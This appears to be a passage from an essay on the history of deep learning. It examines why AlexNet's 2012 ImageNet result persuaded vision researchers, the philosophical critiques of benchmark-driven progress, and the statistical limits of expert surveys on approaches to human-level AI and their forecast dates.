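ImageNet was far bigger than PASCAL VOC, the contest that vision researchers knew best. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, PASCAL VOC had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010, while the ImageNet challenge that year had 1,000 categories and 1,461,406 images. The main difference was variety. ImageNet had only about one and a half times as many images per category, and even that overstates the difference, because PASCAL photographs often show several objects. A program might do well on 20 categories because of some quirk in how people photograph cars and aeroplanes, but such quirks were very unlikely to explain good results on 1,000.

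Dotan and Milli quote Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, as saying it was "so clear" that someone who did really well on ImageNet "could solve image recognition".

Size can't be the whole explanation, though. Cireşan's group had trained networks to recognise Chinese characters in nearly four times as many categories as the ImageNet competition. ImageNet was also just as big in 2010 and 2011, when, as Dotan and Milli note, it was only a "taster" competition held alongside PASCAL VOC.

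AlexNet's relative lead was smaller than the traffic sign winner's. AlexNet made 37 percent fewer errors than the runner-up, while the traffic sign winner had made about two thirds fewer than the next best program. But AlexNet led by about ten percentage points, compared with about one for the traffic sign winner, because the older methods still got a quarter of ImageNet wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that machine learning relies too much on benchmarks, cites evidence that small changes to a test, or to the random numbers used in training, can affect scores by more than the gains researchers report. A ten-point lead was too large for such changes to erase.

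The ImageNet contest's rules made the score more trustworthy. Entrants never saw the labels of the test images and had to submit their predictions to a server. Vision researchers were used to this because the organisers had modelled much of it on PASCAL VOC. But the contests that Schmidhuber's group won also had secret test sets, so secrecy alone doesn't explain why the 2012 result was more persuasive.

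AlexNet's opponents probably mattered more. It beat experienced groups from Oxford, Tokyo and Xerox that used the same methods as most vision researchers. In the earlier traffic sign contest, the winner's closest rival was another convolutional network. Vision researchers could have dismissed that result as a contest between neural networks on a task that suited them, though there seems to be no record of anyone doing so.

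| Result | Ordinary photographs | Categories | Open contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters, 2011 | No | 3,755 | Yes |
| Traffic signs, 2011 | Only of signs | 43 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, February 2012 | Yes, but tiny | 10 | No |
| Google's network on 16,000 processors, 2012 | Yes | About 20,000 | No |
| AlexNet, autumn 2012 | Yes | 1,000 | Yes |

AlexNet is the only one of these results that combined ordinary photographs, many categories and an open contest. Five cases are too few to tell which of these three features mattered most. The Google network comes closest to combining all three, and it was 70 percent better than the best earlier system. But it took 16,000 processors, so hardly anyone could check the result. AlexNet needed two graphics cards and its code was public, so a sceptic with a few thousand dollars could find out whether it worked.

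### What vision researchers had asked for

Jitendra Malik had told Hinton that vision researchers would need to see results on the real-world datasets they used to be convinced. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher, gives a similar explanation in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' opinions. He says that deep learning carried a stigma and that researchers began to reconsider only after it did remarkably well on a test most of them knew how to interpret.

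This would explain why the CVPR paper had so little effect. It reached vision researchers a few months before the ImageNet result, but its main claims were about digits and traffic signs. Those researchers regarded both MNIST and CIFAR-10 as toy datasets.

If vision researchers had a standard in mind before 2012, that would also help explain why AlexNet did not persuade everyone at once. The dataset they trusted most was still PASCAL VOC, so one would expect the ImageNet result to impress them but leave some waiting for a result on PASCAL. They argued about this in Florence, and many of their doubts faded after R-CNN beat the older detectors on PASCAL a year later. This explanation fits the dates best, although the evidence that anyone stated the condition in advance is Malik's own recollection.

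ImageNet probably brought forward the switch to deep learning in computer vision by a few years at most. Speech researchers had already switched without it, and Google had founded its deep learning laboratory, Google Brain, in 2011, according to Koch and Peterson. Wilson seems to overstate the effect of benchmarks like ImageNet in suggesting that without them, researchers might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, or might still not have accepted it.

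### How benchmarks prepared the way

People who judge methods only by their scores switch methods much more readily than people who also want a theory. Koch and Peterson trace this focus on scores to speech recognition in the 1980s. DARPA, the defence research agency that was AI's main American funder, had been disappointed by the field, and in 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at the agency, proposed a way to measure what it was getting for its money. Researchers would compete for the highest accuracy on data they had not seen, and would then have to share their methods.

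The first contest, in 1987, had two entries. A Carnegie Mellon University team used rules written by people, and the company BBN used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learns from recordings which sounds and words tend to follow one another. BBN's model won narrowly, though linguists had derided such models as "dumb engineering". The win might have been a fluke, so DARPA invited five more teams the next year, and the statistical approach won easily.

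As in 2012, an unfashionable method became practical once there was enough data and computing power, and a contest settled an argument that years of debate had not. The way vision researchers responded to AlexNet had thus been normal in a neighbouring field for 25 years.

Koch and Peterson also describe how researchers gave up the learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples that often appeared in early machine learning papers. Learning curves show which methods learn well from little data. Researchers gradually replaced them with tables of final accuracies, in which a method ranks no lower for needing a million labelled photographs. State-of-the-art scores also became more or less a requirement for publication at the main conferences. After 2012, the safest way to get such a score was to start from a deep network and improve it slightly, whatever a researcher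 thought of neural networks.

*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a preprint that makes much the same case, describes a "symbiosis" between deep learning and benchmarks. Benchmarks reward accuracy, and large networks excel at it. The networks are also so hard to understand that they are difficult to judge any other way.

Koch and Peterson estimate that publication on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while publication on other methods stayed roughly flat. The other methods' share fell because the field grew, not because everyone who used them gave them up. The timing is consistent with ImageNet causing the rise, but it fits the successes in speech recognition and the Merck drug contest nearly as well. Researchers already ranked methods by accuracy in 2011, so that habit explains why they were ready to switch, but not why they didn't switch after that year's traffic sign contest.

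Some researchers still objected years later to using methods with so little theory behind them. In 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy while accepting an award at NeurIPS for earlier work. Yann LeCun replied that sticking to methods just because they come with a theory is like looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

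### Dotan and Milli's objection

ImageNet may have persuaded people without giving them good enough reason to change methods. Dotan, a philosopher, and Milli, a computer scientist, argue that no contest could do that by itself. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers commit themselves to a "model-type", such as neural networks or support vector machines. They spend years improving it because they expect its success on one problem to carry over to others.
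2. Model-types need different resources. One method may be more accurate with a few hundred examples and another with a million, in which case neither is simply better.
3. ImageNet supplied a huge number of labelled images and put no price on computing. Deep networks do best under those conditions.
4. Anyone who took the result as proof that deep learning was the better method therefore also accepted, perhaps without noticing, that those were the right conditions for comparing methods.
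5. As more people accepted this, companies produced chips, datasets and free software for neural networks, which gave them a further advantage in the next comparison.

AlexNet's design needed a large dataset to work well. When Zeiler and Fergus trained a similar network on the small Caltech 101 dataset alone, it classified only about half as many images correctly as older methods did. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their own results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

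Dotan and Milli add that the choice of conditions has political and social consequences. Expensive computing favours rich companies and uses a lot of energy, and collecting huge datasets can threaten privacy. Someone who cares about these consequences could accept that AlexNet had the lowest error and still deny that it was progress.

The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists usually work within a paradigm, a shared way of doing research, and spend their time extending it to more problems and making it more precise. Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, argued that when a prediction fails, scientists protect the core of their theory by blaming something else, such as the instruments. Deep learning researchers do both. They apply networks to one new problem after another, and when a network fails, they may blame its settings or a shortage of data before they blame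 neural networks in general.

Dotan and Milli use an example from Lakatos to show why one experiment can't settle which of two rival theories is better. Newton's early theory of light focused on refraction (the bending of light), and Huygens's focused on interference (the way waves combine). An experiment on refraction might favour Newton's theory, but only for someone who already thinks refraction is the more important problem.

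Dotan and Milli acknowledge that the comparison breaks down because a neural network is not a theory. Newton's laws describe the world and may be false, whereas a support vector machine is only more or less useful. This matters for Kuhn's most controversial idea, incommensurability, the lack of a common measure between rival paradigms. Kuhn thought that supporters of different paradigms mean different things by the same words ("mass" means one thing to Newton and another to Einstein), observe the world differently and apply different standards of success. Dotan and Milli keep only the disagreement about standards. The other two ideas hardly apply here, since the researchers in Florence all understood what an error rate was and nobody disputed AlexNet's.

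That makes their claim more modest and easier to defend, but it also means the disagreement was less deep than those Kuhn described. The history of the contest weakens the claim further. NEC and Xerox won in 2010 and 2011 with hand-designed features and the same kind of training set, so prominent users of the older methods had agreed to compete with a million labelled images before any deep network entered. They are very unlikely to have chosen those conditions to favour neural networks. But the contest was then secondary to PASCAL VOC, and its conditions became the standard for the whole field only after AlexNet won.

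### Whether later successes answer the objection

The obvious reply to Dotan and Milli is that deep networks later beat older methods on other benchmarks, including small datasets. Networks already trained on ImageNet did so on Caltech 256 and in object detection on PASCAL VOC, so the method didn't need a million images for every new task.

Neural networks mostly kept their advantage when researchers went back to the older tests, which answers a good part of the objection that ImageNet was an arbitrary test that happened to suit them. Dotan and Milli could still say in 2020 that deep learning did less well at causal, logical and probabilistic reasoning, but even that argument has become weaker. By 2024 Koch and Peterson were listing the solving of mathematical theorems among deep learning's achievements.

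But somebody still had to pay for the first round of training, with its million labelled photographs. The later successes justify the belief that deep networks recognise images better, but all these later tests measured accuracy too. Winning them therefore can't show that accuracy is worth the energy used, the loss of privacy, or the loss of methods that people can understand, so Dotan and Milli's argument about what the field should value still holds.

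The successes also came too late to justify anyone's belief in October 2012, but researchers did not need that justification to start experimenting. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), writing about scientists who use deep learning in their own fields, distinguish whether an idea is worth pursuing from whether it is true. They argue that an idea becomes more worth pursuing if researchers expect to learn more from it or to use fewer resources on it. AlexNet gave vision researchers reason to expect both. A person who gave convolutional networks a one in four chance of working for object detection could sensibly spend three months finding out. Dotan and Milli are right that one contest could not justify a permanent change of method, but it was enough to justify the experiments that followed.

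### From one score to a wider belief

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, offer a way to check how much a benchmark result supports. They borrow it from psychology, where researchers have long asked what an intelligence test measures. Their basic formula is

M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the additional assumptions, and I for the conclusion. (The symbol ∧ means "and".) The scores alone do not imply the conclusion, so anyone who draws it has to state the assumptions and look for evidence for each. For ImageNet they divide the route from a score to a claim about progress in image classification into three steps.

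Using a model's accuracy on test images to predict its accuracy on similar images requires a test set that is large, randomly drawn and independent of the models. In 2012 this inference was well supported because there were 100,000 test images and their labels were hidden. Researchers later worried that years of competition on the same data had produced models that suited only those images. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested this by collecting new images in the same way as the originals. Models including AlexNet did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new images, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

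In a 2019 conference paper that Dotan and Milli quote, Simon Kornblith and colleagues wrote that nobody had systematically tested the assumption that better ImageNet models do better on other vision tasks. They tested 16 ImageNet-trained models on other image classification tasks, and the models kept almost exactly the same order, which largely supports the assumption for classification. Error rates, however, do not carry over between datasets, and they can rise sharply after small changes to the images.

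ImageNet gives each photograph one correct label, although about 20 percent of them could plausibly have several. Top-5 error measures only whether that label is among a program's five guesses, regardless of how reasonable the other guesses are. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the answer "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counts as correct. A program that suggests two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign is marked wrong, even if the dog is sitting in a street and every guess is reasonable.

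Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is a good guide to which of two models classifies images better, but not to how many mistakes either will make on other datasets. But their best evidence on rankings comes from comparing neural networks with each other. The question in 2012 was whether a neural network would beat hand-designed features on other datasets, so the experiments of 2013 are more relevant.

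In October 2012, a careful researcher could be confident that AlexNet was better than its rivals on photographs like ImageNet's, but needed further evidence to expect the same on other datasets. Some of that evidence came from contests and benchmarks that Cireşan's group had already won with deep convolutional networks, on traffic signs, Chinese characters and CIFAR-10. These wins had persuaded few people on their own. Once AlexNet had shown that the method worked on a large set of ordinary photographs, they became good reasons to think that its success was not peculiar to ImageNet.

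Those three steps support conclusions only about images. Successes in speech recognition and the Merck contest gave some reason to believe that neural networks would work on other kinds of problems, but the ImageNet score did not. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare such chains of reasoning to a bridge with several spans, where the failure of one may bring down the conclusion. An argument from the ImageNet score to human-level AI would need many more steps than the argument about image classification.

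## Surveys on which approach would lead to human-level AI, 2009 to 2013

Three surveys of experts between 2009 and 2013 included a question about which kind of design would lead to human-level AI. Two took place before AlexNet won the ImageNet competition. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the third, which began in November 2012, about a month after the Florence workshop. The surveys asked different questions of different people, so comparing their answers does not show how far opinion had moved.

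### Two small polls before AlexNet

In March 2009, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a conference in Washington on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they reported the results in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). Researchers who use the term AGI want to build a machine with broad, human-like abilities, whereas most AI researchers work on particular tasks. Eleven respondents were academics, including six doctoral students. Most of the others did or led research at companies and independent organisations, and one was a patent attorney. Nobody seems to have recorded the response rate.

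The participants said what kind of software they expected the first AGIs to use. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the options were neural networks, probability theory, logic that allows for uncertainty, evolutionary learning, a large hand-coded store of knowledge, mathematical theory, nonlinear dynamical systems, and a combination of several of these. The journal article on the survey, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), reports that a majority favoured a combination. Probability theory had the most supporters of any single technique, but only a few. The 2010 summary gives no figure for neural networks.

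A combined design could easily contain a neural network, so participants who voted for one were voting against relying on neural networks alone, not against using them. Some participants pointed out that well-funded projects committed to a single approach, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, had failed before. Many also thought that progress depended more on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people than on money. Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, thought that people only had to make the networks bigger and faster.

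*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) describes an informal poll at a conference of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on 16 January 2011. The poll collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41 percent. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in other computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy, with the rest spread over many fields. The form defined human-level machine intelligence as intelligence that "can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity or social skills.

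One question was "How similar will the first human-level machine intelligence be to the human brain?" Respondents circled the most likely of three options, and 32 of them answered:

- 8 chose a design extremely close to biology, such as whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into software.
- 12 chose a design substantially inspired by biology.
- 12 chose a completely artificial design, which would resemble a brain about as much as a plane resembles a bird.

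Sandberg and Bostrom say this result is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. If all three options were equally popular among such people, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about six times in ten.

The options also don't separate neural networks from other methods. A respondent could reasonably have called a convolutional network brain-inspired, since Fukushima's layered design drew on findings about the visual cortex. Another could have called the same network completely artificial because of its use of backpropagation and graphics chips.

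Sandberg and Bostrom also asked for any milestone that would make the respondent expect human-level machine intelligence within five years, a question that bears more directly on how these people might have taken the ImageNet result. Nine of the 24 answers they list were an emulated animal brain or a machine as intelligent as an animal, from a mouse to an ape. Others included passing the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass for a person), a machine with a toddler's intelligence, and winning a formal debate. The nearest to image recognition was "gradual identification of objects", with parking spaces, dining chairs and students in a class as examples. That respondent seems to have meant picking out particular objects from a group of unknown size, which AlexNet could not do.

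AlexNet's win would therefore not have met any respondent's milestone. But the question set a very high standard, and a result can raise someone's opinion of a method without convincing them that human-level AI is five years away.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Vincent Müller, a philosopher, and Nick Bostrom, who had also worked on the 2011 poll, invited about 550 people from four groups.

| Group | When asked | Replies | Response rate |
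|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, in Thessaloniki | November 2012 | 43 of 88 | 49% |
| Participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford | December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | 26 of about 250 | 10% |
| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | May 2013 | 29 of 100 | 29% |
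| All | | 170 of 549 | 31% |

They defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". The 2011 poll used a different standard, based on cognitive tasks instead of professions. They first asked which research approaches "might contribute the most to the development of such HLMI", and respondents could select any number.

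| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| Methods nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
| Unlisted methods that at least one researcher already knows | 23.7% |
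| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| Theory of algorithmic complexity | 20.7% |
| No method will ever help | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian nets | 2.6% |

(An integrated cognitive architecture is a single design that joins up abilities such as memory, planning and perception. An embodied system learns through a body, as Andrej Karpathy suspected a computer might have to.)

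The percentages add up to about 474, so the average respondent ticked nearly five boxes. A tick meant that an approach was among the several that might contribute most, so someone who ticked "artificial neural networks" may have had more hope for cognitive science. The average option got 28 percent. Neural networks did clearly better, but about 60 percent of respondents didn't tick them, even though they could tick other approaches as well.

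Müller and Bostrom call the options "an eclectic mix drawn from many sources" and say the particular choices are not very significant. They asked this question first partly so that respondents would think about what HLMI would involve before naming a year. The list was adequate for that purpose, but it is a poor basis for ranking approaches because it mixes academic disciplines, techniques and resources. It included neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, all of which AlexNet had needed. A respondent influenced by AlexNet might have ticked all three or only neural networks, and Müller and Bostrom do not report how many people did either.

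One anonymous respondent complained that there should have been a box for machine learning in general instead of one for neural networks. This is a serious gap, because a researcher who thought that machines would have to learn from data, but had no opinion on which method, had no suitable box to tick. Support vector machines were not on the list either.

The survey form is dated September 2012, so Müller and Bostrom probably chose the options before AlexNet won. If so, neural networks, large datasets and faster hardware were already plausible enough to include.

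The last figure in the table, 2.6 percent, is probably a mistake, because four people out of 170 would be 2.4 percent and five would be 2.9 percent. The survey's website, PT-AI, gives the same figure, so if it is an error, it did not arise in printing the article.

### How much the 39.6 percent can bear

If the 170 respondents were a random sample of all AI experts, the usual formula would give a 95 percent range for the share of experts who would tick neural networks:

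0.396 ± 1.96 × √(0.396 × 0.604 / 170) ≈ 0.396 ± 0.074,

or about 32 to 47 percent. The true range is slightly wider, because Müller and Bostrom counted anyone who belonged to two groups twice, and there were therefore fewer than 170 separate people.

Cognitive science led neural networks by 8.3 percentage points. The margin of error on that gap would be about 10.5 points if ticking one box were unrelated to ticking the other, so the order could be due to chance. Neural networks led logic-based systems by 18.3 points, well outside a margin of just under 10, so these respondents thought better of neural networks than of symbolic AI.

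The respondents, however, were not a random sample. Two thirds of the replies (115 of 170) came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. The AGI conferences in Oxford alone supplied 42 percent, although AGI researchers are a small minority in the field. This mix of respondents affected the result for whole brain emulation. Müller and Bostrom report that 46 percent of the AGI group selected it, while none of the most cited authors did. About two thirds of the people who selected it must therefore have come from the AGI group, and it would have ranked last in a survey of the most cited authors alone.

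Müller and Bostrom found no other significant differences between the groups, which suggests that the figure for neural networks does not depend so heavily on the AGI researchers. But only 29 of the most cited authors replied, which gives a margin of error of about 18 points either way. A ten-point difference between them and the AGI group could easily have gone undetected.

About 67 respondents ticked neural networks, but 379 of the people invited did not reply, far more than the number who did. If none of those 379 would have ticked the box, the share among everyone invited would be 12 percent, and if all of them would have, it would be 81 percent. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the calculation shows that missing replies could distort the estimate much more than sampling error.

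Some people apparently didn't respond because of their opinions. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had been a main speaker in Thessaloniki, refused to fill in the questionnaire, calling it "biased". Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random, pressed them to reply, and got three answers. They compared the years these three people gave with those of the other respondents, but published no similar comparison for the approaches. Sceptics like Dreyfus would presumably have left most of the boxes empty, including the one for neural networks.

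### What the respondents wrote

The form ended with space for comments. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* contains 70 comments, written between November 2012 and mid-2013, so respondents impressed by AlexNet could have said so.

None of the 70 comments mentions ImageNet, AlexNet or deep learning. Three mention Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the television quiz Jeopardy! in February 2011. One names self-driving cars, and two more refer to machines that control or drive cars. The words "neural networks" appear only in the complaint about the missing box.

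The computer scientist Bart Selman came closest to describing deep learning. He called recent successes such as Watson and self-driving cars "both exciting and somewhat concerning", and thought that the combination of large amounts of data, more computing power and AI techniques was speeding up the field. He did not mention AlexNet, which the same combination had made possible. Another respondent cited Watson to argue that people always belittle a task once a machine can do it. A third thought that a bundle of specialised programs, including something like Watson for medicine and law, might be able to do the work of most professions without being generally intelligent.

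Opinions on recent progress varied widely. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, wrote that it was rapid, though he gave no examples. Robert Wenzel, who had attended several conferences in the 1990s and the AGI conference in 2012, had seen no significant progress since then. One anonymous respondent thought only "automatic learning" was promising, but that it would need many decades and methods nobody had yet invented. Fabio Bonsignorio wrote that robotics was moving away from a combination of mechanics, electronics and machine learning, towards reverse engineering the intelligence of animals.

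ImageNet's absence from the comments is suggestive but weak evidence. The respondents who wrote about recent successes mentioned Watson, a quiz program from nearly two years earlier. However, comments were optional, the form asked for brief ones, and most respondents used the space to criticise the questions or discuss how intelligent machines would affect society. Even if 4 percent of such experts had been inclined to mention ImageNet, there would be about a 1 in 17 chance that none of 70 comments did. Three mentions of Watson against none of ImageNet is also a small difference. If respondents had been equally likely to mention either, there would be a 1 in 8 chance that all three mentions were of Watson.

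### The missing baseline

Measuring a change would require answers to Müller and Bostrom's question from similar people before autumn 2012, but nobody seems to have collected any. Müller and Bostrom could have surveyed participants at the Thessaloniki conference in October 2011, a year before AlexNet won, but they did not survey them until November 2012.

None of the earlier surveys can fill the gap:

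- In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled 67 computer scientists and included a question on what brain studies would contribute to machine intelligence. This is roughly the right subject, but forty years too early.
- The 2009 survey had 21 respondents, all from an AGI conference, and offered a combined design as a single option.
- The 2011 poll asked how closely the first human-level AI would resemble a brain, not which methods would help to build it.
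- Another 2011 survey, of 60 people at that year's AGI conference, had only two questions. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*, the results concerned when AGI would arrive and whether it would benefit humanity.

Probability theory was the most popular single technique in 2009, while Bayesian nets, a standard way of reasoning with probabilities, came last in Müller and Bostrom's survey less than four years later. This doesn't show that AI researchers had lost faith in probability, because the respondents were different, the later survey offered more than twice as many options, and "Bayesian nets" is a much narrower label. Sandberg and Bostrom met the same problem when they compared the even split in their own survey with the strong preference for combined designs two years earlier, and they pointed out that the 2009 survey had offered more methods.

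Comparing the groups within Müller and Bostrom's survey does not help much either. If news of AlexNet had been spreading between November 2012 and May 2013 and raising hopes for neural networks, the groups surveyed later might have chosen that approach more often. Müller and Bostrom found no significant difference between the groups. But the groups differed in more than when they were surveyed, since the first consisted largely of theorists, many of them critical of bold claims about AI, and the last of senior technical researchers. All four groups also replied after the contest.

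Müller and Bostrom hoped that someone would repeat their questionnaire to track changes over time. In July 2014, they published an online version that anyone could fill in (Müller and Bostrom 2014, *Questionnaire*). It could not supply the missing earlier figure, and people who choose to answer online are not comparable with invited experts.

Even with an ideal earlier survey for comparison, only a large change would have been detectable. With 170 different respondents in each survey, the margin of error on the difference would be a little over ten percentage points. If AlexNet had raised support for neural networks from 32 to 40 percent in a few months, that would have been a real shift, but it would have fallen within the margin of error.

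In the months after AlexNet's win, about 40 percent of an unusual group of experts thought that neural networks might be among the main contributors to human-level AI. That figure doesn't show whether support had risen sharply from 20 percent, stayed the same, or fallen.

Müller and Bostrom also checked whether the approaches people selected were related to when they expected HLMI. They had wondered, for example, whether people who thought machines would need bodies would give later dates. They found no relevant correlations, but they give no figures, and a weak link could be hard to detect among 170 people who selected nearly five approaches each. If respondents who had hopes for neural networks did expect HLMI at about the same time as the others, many more of them could have become hopeful about neural networks after AlexNet without changing the typical forecast much.

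## Surveys on when human-level AI would arrive, 1972 to 2024

After ticking the approaches they thought promising, Müller and Bostrom's respondents had to name the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. Many surveys of this kind include a similar question, and people usually quote the median answer for 50 percent. A median of 2040 means that half of the respondents expected the chance to reach 50 percent before 2040 and half expected it later.

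If the image contests persuaded experts that human-level AI was closer, these medians should have moved to earlier years after 2012. No clear move appears until 2023. However, the surveys differ so much that they could have missed a fairly large shift.

### Two early polls

In 1972, Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take computers to reach adult human-level intelligence. Müller and Bostrom, working from his graph, report that 0 percent said 5 years, 1 percent said 10, 17 percent said 20, 19 percent said 50 and 25 percent said more than 50. These figures add up to only 62, so they may be numbers of people rather than percentages. Either way, the median of these answers was 50 years, or 2022.

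In 2006, participants at a Dartmouth College conference on AI used wireless devices to vote on when machines would be able to simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence." Of 123 voters, 23 said within 50 years, 50 said it would take longer, and 50 said never. On the same day, participants voted on when people would understand the basic steps of human thinking well enough for a machine to simulate it. Of 89 voters, 44 said within 50 years, including a few who thought people already did.

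The Dartmouth vote implies a median later than 2056, later than in almost any survey since. But "every aspect" is a very demanding phrase, and the same audience gave much more hopeful answers to a different question, so the vote does not show that experts became far more optimistic between 2006 and 2012.

### The surveys since 2009

The polls of 2009, 2011 and 2012 to 2013 reached small groups that included many people with a special interest in AGI. The first large survey of machine learning researchers came in 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 NIPS or ICML conferences, and 352 replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

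AI Impacts has since repeated that survey three times. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) used almost identical questions and recruited from the same two conferences. The 2023 survey kept nearly all the questions but recruited from six conferences and journals. AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, gives the latest survey's main result alongside those of the three earlier surveys.

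| When | Who answered | What the machine must do | Year for a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | Pass the Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| March 2009 | The same 21 people | Do research worthy of a Nobel Prize | 2045 | 36 |
| January 2011 | 35 people at an Oxford conference | Substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 | 39 |
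| November 2012 to May 2013 | Four groups of experts, 170 replies | Carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 | 27 |
| May 2013 | The 29 most cited AI authors among those 170 | The same | 2050 | 37 |
| May to June 2016 | 352 machine learning researchers | Accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 | 45 |
| 2017 | AI experts in a survey by Toby Walsh | Almost the same as in 2016 | 2061 | 44 |
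| June to August 2022 | 738 machine learning researchers | The same as in 2016 | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | The same as in 2016 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | The same as in 2016 | 2042 | 18 |

(Years ahead for the whole 2012 to 2013 survey count from 2013. Some accounts of the 2022 survey imply 2060 instead of 2059.)

One figure in the table conflicts with another published source. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives 2040 for the most cited authors, but Müller and Bostrom's own article gives 2050. AI Impacts lists the same three dates for this group as for all respondents combined, so someone probably copied the wrong row.

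Müller and Bostrom mention a suspicion that AI predictions cluster around "in 25 years or so", whenever people make them. The figures in the last column range from 18 to 45 years, which gives this little support. But the predicted year barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The expected wait shortened by about eight years, six of which were due to the passage of time.

### Why the dates are hard to compare

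Müller and Bostrom define human-level AI as a machine that can match a typical person in most professions. In the later surveys, the machine must beat human workers at every task and cost less. A machine could meet the first definition and still be a poor surgeon, or do a clerk's work well but cost twice the clerk's salary. Grace and colleagues chose the stricter definition deliberately and point out that, other things being equal, surveys with easier definitions should produce earlier dates. Unlike both of these, the 2011 definition leaves out physical work such as folding laundry.

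Nobody can correct for differences in definition by adding a fixed number of years, because respondents don't treat definitions logically. Grace and colleagues asked some people about HLMI and others about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should come no later than HLMI, when machines can do every task. But respondents put full automation 122 years away, compared with 45 for HLMI.

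The people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher, which may have made the whole problem look harder. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports an even larger gap among people who had to give probabilities for fixed dates. Their median probability within 20 years was 10 percent for HLMI but 0.01 percent for full automation.

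The form of the question also matters. Half of the respondents in 2016 estimated when the chance of HLMI would reach 50 percent, and their median answer was 40 years away. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 40 years, and their median answer was 30 percent. The two groups were samples of the same population and the questions were logically equivalent, but the groups disagreed about whether HLMI was as likely as not by the 2050s.

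The surveys before 2016 asked only for years, which tends to produce earlier dates. The series that began in 2016 combines both forms, and it calculates the group's date differently too. For each respondent i, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve Fᵢ(t), which gives that person's chance of HLMI within t years. They then averaged the curves,

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n,

and found the t at which F(t) reaches 50 percent.

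The date when the group's averaged curve reaches 50 percent can differ from the median of people's individual dates. For example, if three respondents give HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving within 20, 40 and 100 years respectively, the median is 40 years. If they put the chance of HLMI within 40 years at 75, 50 and 10 percent, the average is 45 percent, so the averaged curve reaches 50 percent a little later than 40 years. The table's figure of 45 years for 2016 comes from averaging curves in this way, whereas the earlier surveys reported ordinary medians.

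AI Impacts also published ordinary medians for the people in 2016 who named years, so this part of the difference can be removed. The next table shows how many years ahead each group put the three levels of probability.

| Survey | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 17 | 39 | 139 |
| 2012 to 2013, all respondents | 9 | 27 | 62 |
| 2013, most cited authors only | 11 | 37 | 57 |
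| 2016, people who named years | 15 | 40 | 100 |

(Grace and colleagues give the 50 percent date on this question as 2057, which is about 40 years from the survey.)

### Looking for a shift after 2012

The median date fell from 2050 in a January 2011 survey, before AlexNet's win, to 2040 in a survey that began in November 2012, after it. This shift could reflect a real change in expectations, but there are three good reasons to doubt it.

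The later survey had the easier definition. It also drew heavily on AGI researchers, whose median was 2040, compared with 2048 to 2050 for the other three groups. The 2011 figure is also very uncertain. The middle half of its 35 respondents gave years in the 40-year range from 2040 to 2080. If the answers followed a bell curve, the margin of error on the median would be about 1.96 × 1.25 × (40 / 1.35) / √35 ≈ 12 years either way, more than the difference between the two surveys. Sandberg and Bostrom described their 2011 poll as having "limited reliability and validity".

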